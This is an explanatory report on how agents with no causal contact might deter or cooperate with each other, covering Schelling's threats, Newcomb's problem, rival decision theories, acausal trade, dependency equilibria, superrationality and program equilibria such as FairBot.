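# Deterrence by mutual knowledge between agents with no causal contact

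## Agents that cannot reach each other, and how their choices can still be linked

Deterrence means preventing an act by giving whoever might commit it reason to expect no gain from it. Between states, or between a court and a burglar, it works through contact. One side warns the other and penalises it if it ignores the warning. Decision theorists and game theorists have also studied two agents that can never communicate, trade or fight, but that each know something about how the other reasons. An agent here is anything that chooses acts based on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. What the agents know about each other may make it pointless for either to exploit the other. Whether it does depends partly on how much they know and partly on how one settles an old dispute about what makes a choice rational.

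### What isolation takes away from ordinary deterrence

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a statement that, if the other side misbehaves, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot.

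Because nobody wants to carry out a threat that has already failed, the threatener has to remove the choice beforehand. It can stake its reputation, hand the decision to someone who would enjoy punishing the target, or put itself where it cannot retreat. It must then tell the target, and the target must believe it. The demand has to concern actions the threatener can see, and the target needs some assurance that it won't be harmed if it complies. Schelling works through a small game in which the target moves first. Without a threat, the target picks the option that gives it 2 and the other player 1. If the other player has visibly committed to answering that option with a move that leaves both with 0, the target does better with its other option, which gives it 1.

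Suppose now that neither agent's act can physically affect the other or anything the other observes. Without this causal contact, nearly all of this machinery fails. The threatener cannot send a message or display its commitment. It also cannot see whether the target complied, so it has nothing to base a conditional response on, and it cannot harm the target itself. Schelling observed that broken communication favours the target. In his example, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, provided that the customer is out before the racketeer commits himself. An isolated target is always in that customer's position, because no threat can reach it.

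Deterrence without causal contact is possible only if agents care about more than what can affect them, and many do. People care about the suffering of strangers they will never meet, and a civilisation might care about what happens in regions it can never visit. An agent that knows how a distant agent reasons may also be able to work out what that agent will do, with no signal passing between them.

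### How choices can be linked without contact

Civilisations too far apart for light to pass between them are the largest example. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, starts from the view that the universe is probably very large or infinite, and that some of its many civilisations contain agents so like humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. Both claims are open to doubt, and the second requires the agents to be very similar to humans. Leslie (1991) imagined an extreme case, a double in the other half of the universe who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. Leslie could then have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" the distant throw, and said explicitly that it is not true causation.

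Someone could reproduce this structure on a practical scale by running two copies of a program on the same inputs in sealed rooms.

A third kind of pair consists of an agent and a predictor of that agent. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and she has since gone away. The isolation is one-way, because the agent cannot affect the predictor, but her earlier act affects the agent through the box. To isolate them in both directions, the predictor would have to be in a distant region,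 making a decision about something there that the agent cares about.

The choices are linked slightly differently in each case. With the two copies, the same reasoning runs twice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one of them return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will show, though neither affects the other. With prediction, only one party needs to do the agent's reasoning, and the other holds some representation of it, such as a mental model or a page of notes. If the representation is accurate, the prediction and the act agree for the same reason that the calculators agree. If it is imperfect, the link is weaker but still exists. With simulation, the predictor runs the agent's reasoning and so has in effect built a copy. An agent who is deliberating may then be unable to tell whether it is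 the original or the simulation.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky and Soares set the game between an agent and her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason the same way. The payoffs are in dollars, which represent how much each player values the outcome.

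| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agents are isolated only until both have chosen, since somebody must then pay them according to both choices. Even exact copies can have conflicting goals. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with two nationalists who live in different countries and share the creed "my country right or wrong". Similarly, two copies with identical code can each want the money for themselves, and so want it to go to different rooms.

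Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the twin cooperates, so the agent uses the same probability of that, p, to evaluate both acts. Cooperating has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars. Defecting has an expected value of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

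Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. The single number p is replaced by two probabilities, that the twin cooperates given that the agent does and that she cooperates given that the agent defects. For an exact copy these are 1 and 0. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so an agent following EDT cooperates.

Policy-based theories also recommend cooperation, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. She asks which output would have the best results, counting the results wherever something computes or predicts that function. If the function returns "cooperate", both twins cooperate. Updateless decision theory, an older related theory, has the agent follow the general policy that would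 have looked best before she learned her situation.

EDT and FDT agree about the twin but not about every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking has no effect on health, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the usual reading, EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. The lesion neither models nor runs the agent's reasoning, so FDT gives the correlation no weight in the choice. Some defenders of EDT have revised the theory so that it permits smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the revised versions also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The difference matters for isolated agents because their similarity may come from shared reasoning or only from a shared trait that correlates with a certain choice.

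### The causal objection

Defenders of CDT accept that the twin will probably do the same, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. By the time the agent deliberates, nothing she can do will change what happens in the other room. A friend who could see into that room would advise her to defect, whichever choice he saw there. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, gives the argument in its usual setting, where the stakes are jail terms. Whether Twin confesses or keeps quiet, one spends less time in jail by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring one about.

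Critics object that cooperators end up with a thousand times as much money. Causal theorists answer that some situations reward irrationality, and that an agent unlucky enough to be in one should still not throw away $1,000. They can add that an agent who foresees Newcomb's problem has good causal reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will affect the prediction. On this view, cultivating the disposition is rational even though taking one box later is not. Likewise, a CDT agent who could bind herself before being copied would commit to cooperating, since the commitment would cause both copies' choices.

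Yudkowsky and Soares use this concession to argue that the predictor and the lesion are different kinds of thing, even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would pay nothing to bind herself against smoking. They also reject the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They hold that the predictor would be unfair if she paid people for using a particular method of deciding, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But she responds only to what people will choose, and anyone can choose one box.

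Neither side has a decisive argument here, because they disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining an alternative. CDT holds the twin's act fixed and varies the agent's own, so it gives weight to a case where one exact copy cooperates while the other defects. That case is impossible if the copies are deterministic and receive the same inputs. This is awkward for CDT when the copies are exact, but much less so as the resemblance loosens, and most real pairs of agents resemble each other only loosely.

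A link between choices deters only agents who treat it as a reason for choosing. Two CDT agents who know they are exact copies of each other will both defect, and their mutual knowledge only makes each more certain that the other will defect.

### Acausal trade, and two kinds of defection

For agents who do count such links, the idea applies to strangers with different goals as well as to copies. In acausal trade, each of two agents works out what the other wants and does some of it, because it expects the other to do the same. The agents need not be alike, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, only a reasonable probability that such an agent exists. Treutlein uses the term only for agents who reach agreement by simulating one another, and distinguishes it from evidential cooperation, in which an agent treats its own choice as a sign of what similar agents choose.

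An example with invented figures shows where the gain comes from. Two civilisations each have 100 units of resources, and each cares about its own goal in both regions. The value of spending on a goal within one region is the square root of the amount spent, so returns diminish. If each spends everything on its own goal, each gets √100, or 10. If each splits its resources evenly between the two goals, each gets √50 from its own region and √50 from the other, about 14.1 in all. If only one splits, it gets about 7.1 and the other gets about 17.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which no court or retaliation can enforce the bargain, so the bargain can hold only if each expects the other's conduct to match its own. Planning to back out at the last moment does not help, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen the plan.

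When the agents are not copies, it is less clear what makes their choices match. Armstrong suggests "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions, and which are true if the agents believe them. But agents could equally well believe there is no link, and then there would be none.

Keeping all 100 units is one kind of defection, a failure to cooperate. Making a threat is another. An isolated threatener cannot strike its target, but it could spend resources in its own region on something the target hates unless it predicts that the target is complying. An agent is discouraged from withholding cooperation when it expects the other to withhold as well. A threatener is discouraged when it expects the target not to yield, because it would then have spent resources on the harm and gained nothing. An agent can be safe from one kind of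 defection and exposed to the other. Schelling remarked that threats often cannot control madmen and small children. An agent that models others carefully and adjusts its conduct to what it finds is a good trading partner, but may be a better target for threats for the same reason.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

All of this depends on what the agents know about each other, and two kinds of shared knowledge are easy to confuse. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defined it for two people by the same unending series of conditions.

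The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge with the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this, so it is mutual knowledge, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, and the fact has become common knowledge.

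Suppose two copies of an agent are in sealed rooms, and each finds a note saying that an exact copy of it is next door, facing the same choice. Each now knows that both have a copy, so that fact is mutual knowledge. But if the note does not say that the other copy received one too, each may wonder whether the other thinks it is alone. A copy that thought it was alone would be reasoning about a different problem, so the agent could no longer assume that both will reach the same decision. Adding a line to the note saying that both rooms have the identical text removes this doubt without either copy sending the other a message.

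Lewis saw that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many beliefs about each other's beliefs, so he built his account from reasons to believe, which an agent may have without spelling them out. He also required the agents to know that they share standards of reasoning and background information. He later regretted the word "knowledge", because nothing in his definition guarantees that what a group believes in this way is true. For example, two isolated agents could each be certain that the other is a copy, and that the other is certain of this too, yet both be wrong.

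## Defecting as evidence that others defect

An agent that considers how its choice correlates with others' choices can lose by defecting, even if nobody notices or responds. If similar agents tend to choose alike, its decision to defect is evidence that the others are defecting too, so it should expect to end up among defectors. How strongly this deters defection depends on the payoffs and on how closely the agents' choices match.

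In a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player believes that the other will match its choice with probability p, whichever choice it makes, its expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, from defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

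| Chance of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the million-dollar game against a psychological twin, the same calculation gives 50.05%, so a very slight tendency to choose alike would be enough. The threshold is this low because defecting adds only $1,000 to what a player gets from a cooperator, while mutual cooperation is worth $999,000 more than mutual defection.

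The partner's probability of cooperating may differ depending on whether the player cooperates or defects, so the two cases need separate numbers. Let a be the probability that the partner cooperates if the player does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 1 + 4b. If a is 90% and b is 60%, these come to 2.7 and 3.4, so the player should defect even though its partner will probably cooperate. Even if a is 100%, cooperating is worth more only if b is below 50%. The player is therefore deterred only if its partner is sufficiently less likely to cooperate when the player defects.

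### Dependency equilibria

The discussion so far covers only one player's beliefs, but both players are reasoning, and their beliefs have to fit together. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. This definition treats the players' choices as independent. In the game above, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player facing a cooperator can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

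Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, gave up the assumption of independence. He starts from a joint probability distribution P over the acts of both players, which represents what they believe about each other. Given this distribution, each act a of a player has a conditional expected utility:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b), summed over the other player's acts b.

Here u(a, b) is the player's payoff when it does a and the other does b. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with positive probability is worth at least as much by this measure as every alternative.

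If the players are certain to cooperate, the probability of anything given that one of them defects is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Spohn therefore treats such a distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability, and compares the limits of V.

Mutual cooperation passes this test. Suppose mutual defection has a small probability ε, each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability ε², and mutual cooperation has the remaining probability. If a player defects, the probability that the other cooperates is ε² / (ε + ε²), which tends to zero as ε does. The value of defecting therefore tends to 1, and the value of cooperating tends to 3. Mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium, because a player would get 5 by defecting if the partner's cooperation were held fixed.

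Aumann had already introduced correlated equilibrium, which allows players' choices to be correlated. One can imagine a mediator who draws a pair of acts at random and privately tells each player its part. The players are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain by disobeying. This doesn't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate has the same beliefs about its partner whether it obeys or not, and so always expects to gain by defecting. In a dependency equilibrium, the player's beliefs about its partner change with the act it is considering.

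The 5/7 threshold also corresponds to a dependency equilibrium. If the two matching outcomes each have probability 5/14 and the two mismatched outcomes each have probability 1/7, then each player cooperates half the time, and cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of 15/7.

Many outcomes qualify as dependency equilibria, which limits what they prove. By Spohn's definition every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection still qualifies. (*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition under which some Nash equilibria fail.) Spohn also proves that any pair of definite acts qualifies if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof assigns the players beliefs under which anyone who departs from the favoured pair expects the other to be playing the Nash equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore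 consistent with both players choosing their best act by this standard, but the proof does not establish that they have good reason to hold those beliefs.

Spohn at first put the idea aside because he doubted that it made sense. If Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's, there appears to be a causal loop. He came to think that a common cause could explain the dependence instead. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, gives the example of the two prisoners in the original story, whose long career of joint crimes gave them plenty of time to shape each other's outlook before the police separated them. The paper also shows that the players do not need common knowledge. It is enough that everyone knows the game, the players' rationality and their linked beliefs, and that everyone knows that everyone knows these things.

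Civilisations that have never been in contact have no shared past. Treutlein points out that any dependence between them must come from the similarity of their reasoning and situations, which one might treat as a logical link or as an abstract sort of common cause. This kind of dependence is harder to establish than a shared past. Spohn's account is also open to an objection from causal theorists. He says that players are free to break the link between their choices, and that they defect if they do. A causal theorist will reply that a rational player should break it.

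### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. He argued that if a problem has an answer that follows from reasoning, all ideal reasoners who face the problem will find it. So in a prisoner's dilemma they will either all cooperate or all defect, and they will cooperate because they can see that this is better for everyone. He called this superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains that "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism".

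In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, this gives a simple rule, which is to choose the best of the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) states the rule formally. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Superrational drivers both swerve, although either could get 3 by driving straight while the other swerves.

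The weak point is the premise that competent reasoners must all reach the same answer. Causal and evidential decision theorists are competent reasoners, yet they disagree about this game, so a player who is told only that the others are rational does not know which theory they follow. Oesterheld therefore distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, the players learn that they are all rational, and in the other, they learn that they think alike about strange decision problems. The second version is a safer basis for cooperating because it directly establishes that their choices are correlated.

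Hofstadter's rule also fails when the players have different options or payoffs, because "doing the same thing" then has no clear meaning. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends it to such games, provided no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that their predictions would still have been correct whatever they had chosen. He then eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself, recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeats.

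One of his games shows how this works. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, with payoffs (5, 6). The row player can guarantee itself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee itself 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top now guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium. The row player would get 7 by switching to Bottom while the column player stayed with Left, but the column player would have foreseen the switch and would not have chosen Left.

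Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive this process and that, if one does, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In some games, none does. The assumption of perfect prediction is also very strong, although he notes that players who merely believe prediction is perfect will act the same way.

### Many agents in a large universe

With more players, a weaker correlation can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter in which 20 people each send in a letter without consulting the others. Sending "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, and sending "D" gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, each gets $38, and if everyone sends D, each gets $5. Someone who switches from D to C gives up $5, so the switch pays if it indicates at least three more cooperators among the other 19. On average, each of them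 needs to be only about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate, compared with 43 points at the 5/7 threshold in the two-player game.

Oesterheld thinks that distant civilisations are playing a game like this one. Suppose that an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It could achieve 1 more unit by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who also value things like art and discovery. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live where there is already plenty of art, but also plenty of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help with the other's goal is evidence that the other is doing the same. Oesterheld also concludes that direct reciprocity isn't needed. An agent should help even those who can do nothing for it, because its choice may be correlated with the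 choices of agents who can help it but whom it cannot help.

Treutlein turned this idea into a formal model. Each of n agents lives in its own region and has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. Agents know their own type but not the types of the others. If all agents of a type act alike, an agent of type t expects

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t), summed over all types t′.

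Here u(t′, t) is the utility that one agent of type t′ produces for agents of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to any particular other agent being of type t′. The first term is the utility the agent produces for itself. When n is large, this term hardly matters, because nearly everything the agent cares about happens elsewhere.

The formula requires value to add up across regions. That holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not for someone who cares about the average. Treutlein also assumes that the number of agents is finite and that the probability of each type is common knowledge. He calls the assumptions about common knowledge unrealistic.

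If the agents' choices are independent, an agent can affect only the first term, so each pursues its own values in its own region. This is the model's Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every agent chooses its best action given its beliefs about the others' types and treats their actions as unaffected by its own.

One of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of agent. A selfish act produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. A compromise produces 2 for both. With only two agents, compromise does worse than selfishness even if their choices are perfectly correlated. If both compromise, each gets 2 + 2 = 4. If both are selfish, each gets 3 from itself and has a 50% chance of another 3 from the other agent, for an average of 4.5. With ten other agents, universal compromise gives each agent 22 and universal selfishness gives an average of 18. Each agent gives up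 the same amount as before by compromising, but ten others may now help it instead of one.

Treutlein extends Spohn's theorem to this setting. A definite plan for all the types is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves none of them worse off than the Bayesian Nash equilibrium does. The proof again relies on each agent believing that, if it departs from the plan, the others are acting selfishly. Treutlein accepts that this rules out very little, so agents who want to cooperate still have to work out which plan the others have in mind.

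### Which compromise, and with whom

The agents cannot negotiate, but each can ask what agreement they would have reached. Treutlein suggests that many would settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. Gains are measured from a baseline called the disagreement point, and the obvious choice is the outcome if all agents are selfish. Another candidate is the threat point, where each player picks the fallback that most improves its own share of the bargain. One of Treutlein's games shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The first player's payoff is listed first, and the labels are this report's own.

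| | Second generous | Second selfish | Second harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First generous** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **First selfish** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The bargaining solution is (4, 4) when the threat point is mutual selfishness at (3, 3). But the second player can do the harmful act instead, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The threat point is then (−3, 2), and the solution becomes (2.5, 4.75). The first player ends up with less than the 3 it would have received from mutual selfishness without a bargain.

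Treutlein proves that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so the right beliefs can support a bargain based on a threat as well as a fair one. He doubts that threats should count here, because nobody explicitly makes one and rational agents should arguably not give in to them. He leaves the choice of baseline open.

A compromise can also break down because some of the agents would do better without the others. In another of Treutlein's examples, there are three agents, each of whom can produce 3 for itself. The first two can instead each produce 2.5 for both members of their pair, or 2 for all three agents. The third can produce at most 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. If the first two leave the third out, they get 5 each. If they reason alike, neither has to worry about leaving alone, since each one's decision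 to leave is evidence that the other is leaving too. So although correlation discourages agents from defecting against those they are correlated with, here it helps two agents defect together against a third.

This is hard to reconcile with Oesterheld's advice to help even those who cannot help back. An agent that follows the advice accepts 4.33 when it could get 5. To justify this, it would have to see excluding the third agent as evidence that it is itself excluded elsewhere, by agents whose position relative to it is like its own position relative to the third.

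A division of payoffs is stable if no subgroup can do better for all its members by leaving. Treutlein shows that a stable division always exists when values add up across regions, provided that the agents outside a departing subgroup respond in the way that is worst for it. In the example, 5, 5 and 3 is stable. But sometimes no stable division leaves everyone at least as well off as universal selfishness. In another example, selfishness gives three agents 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the others do for themselves. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but the third then falls to 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each while keeping the third at 15. Treutlein considers this a strong reason not to use universal selfishness as the baseline. He suggests using instead the best payoff an agent could secure if the others, without making threats, formed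 whichever coalitions were worst for it.

### Correlation between agents who are not copies

The most serious objection is that the correlations may be too weak to matter, or impossible to know. Exact copies clearly make correlated choices, but they usually want the same things, so they have little to trade with each other. The agents worth trading with have different values and may well think differently too.

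Oesterheld concedes part of this. He thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices, such as past behaviour. But he argues that it matters more in a very large universe. Nobody can observe what distant agents do, so one's own choice is a larger part of the evidence, and among so many agents some will surely think about such problems in the same way.

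Treutlein's two-type example shows that even weak correlations can make compromise worthwhile if there are enough agents. Suppose an agent's decision to compromise raises the probability of compromise by w for each other agent of its own type and by d for each agent of the other type. Each additional agent of its own type who compromises lowers its payoff by 1, and each additional one of the other type raises it by 2. With N other agents, half of each type, compromising raises the agent's expected payoff if d is greater than w/2 + 1/N. If w and d are both only one percentage point, this holds when there are more than 200 other agents.

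When correlation is unequal and agents of the same type always choose alike, w is 1 and d must exceed 50 percentage points, however many agents there are. Adding agents of both types increases the possible help from the other type, but it also increases the losses, because everyone of one's own type compromises too. In this example, an agent closely correlated with those who share its values and only loosely with everyone else should not compromise.

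Oesterheld argues, however, that how an agent reasons about cooperation is largely independent of what it wants, which would bring the two correlations closer together. The gains may also be far larger than two to one. At 100 to 1, as in his example of the agent who cares about suffering, d needs to be only slightly more than a hundredth of w. The case for cooperating is therefore much stronger where agents can do a lot for each other while giving up little. A negative correlation would still undermine the case, since cooperating would then be evidence that the others are defecting.

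Game theorists can describe such uneven links. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria between Nash and dependency equilibria, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on which. But somebody still has to draw the graph, and Treutlein lists as unsolved how to assess these dependencies between humans, who have no source code to compare. The reasoning is also circular, because to work out what a distant agent does if one cooperates, one has to know how it answers the same question about oneself. Oesterheld treats the lack of other evidence as a point in the idea's favour, but it also means that nobody can check an estimate of the correlation.

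An agent with no idea how its choice is related to the other agent's has no clear guidance on what to do. In their work on players who may see through each other, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass rule out an act only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this rules out neither cooperating nor defecting, because cooperating might bring 3 when defecting would have brought 1, and defecting might bring 5 when cooperating would have brought 0.

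### What people do

Hofstadter tried his argument on 20 friends and colleagues, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each sent in one choice, which applied to their games with all 19 others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Martin Gardner, who had written about Newcomb's problem and saw its resemblance to the contest, was among the defectors. One contest cannot measure a correlation, but these thoughtful people, who knew that the others were thoughtful too, did not all make the same choice.

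The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a more controlled test, published in 1992 as *Thinking Through Uncertainty*. Eighty Princeton students played a series of games on a computer, supposedly against a different student each time. In some prisoner's dilemmas, they learned the other's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected and 16% of the time when they knew the other had cooperated. When they did not know, they cooperated 37% of the time.

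Cooperating only when the other's choice is unknown is odd on a causal view, because someone who would defect whatever the other did has no reason to cooperate when unsure. It makes sense if people treat their own choice as a sign of the other's, since they have no use for the sign once they know what the other chose. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if they could influence the other's choice without really believing they can. Spohn and his colleagues reject that kind of charge against dependency equilibria, because two choices can be correlated without either influencing the other. The students may also simply not have thought through the two cases separately, and the percentages don't show which explanation is right. Even when they did not know the other's choice, the students defected 63% of the time.

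## Strategies that depend on the other agent's strategy

An agent can also be deterred by one that is nothing like it, if it knows that the other cooperates only with cooperators. Courts and states work on this principle, but they respond to acts they have seen. An isolated agent can't see what the other does, so it can respond only to how the other decides, and only if it knows enough about that to predict what the other will do.

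In the clearest case, which game theorists study, the agents are computer programs. Suppose two programs run in separate sealed rooms, and each program has a copy of the other's code. Nothing that happens in one room can affect the other, but each program can work out what the other will do and choose accordingly.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program has access to its own source code and the other's, and outputs an act. The players then receive the original game's payoffs for that pair of acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program if the other player's stayed the same.

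The oldest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites four separate works for it, the earliest from 1984. Suppose one player submits this program in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. There, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If the second player submits the same program, both get 3. If the second player submits anything else, the first program defects, and the second player gets at most 1. Nobody can get 5 against this program, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate.

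The equilibrium depends on both players writing exactly the same text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space would break it. It would also break if one player wrote "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other wrote "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Both players would then get 1, although both meant to cooperate. Players can avoid this by talking beforehand and agreeing on a text, which isolated agents cannot do.

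### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposed programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The original versions could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapted them to computers with limited resources.

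His main example, FairBot, searches every mathematical proof up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the rules of proof are sound, meaning that they never prove anything false, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is very short, and defects against one that always defects.

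When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is hard to see because each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either wrongly predicted defection or gave a bad argument for cooperation.

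The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only if it can also prove p. This is surprising because trusting proofs in this way seems harmless. Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

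For two FairBots, let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of p within the length limit. Each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so p is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it. It can therefore prove that if p is provable, p is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove p.
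4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence S, which logicians can construct to mean "if S is provable, then p is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove p, so p is true by step 2. Therefore, if S is provable, p is true. This is what S states, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, p is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove p.

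Critch showed that the proof fits within a finite limit on length. If both FairBots search proofs of up to k characters, the proof that they cooperate is a general argument with the number k filled in. Writing k takes only about as many characters as k has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and fits once k is large enough. If k is too small, both searches fail and the programs defect.

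The result also holds for programs that aren't identical. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and to search further when the other's code is longer. Two strangers could write the programs in different programming languages, as long as the limits on the proof searches are high enough and the proof system is suitable.

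### Why no program can defect while FairBot cooperates

Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. The second one's answer cannot affect the first one's, so a causal decision theorist might say that the second should print "defect", because it would then get 5 instead of 3.

Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system cannot prove that a program that defects will cooperate. As with exact copies, the causal argument relies on an impossible case. Against FairBot, the other player can get only 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, or 0 if it cooperates but FairBot fails to find the proof.

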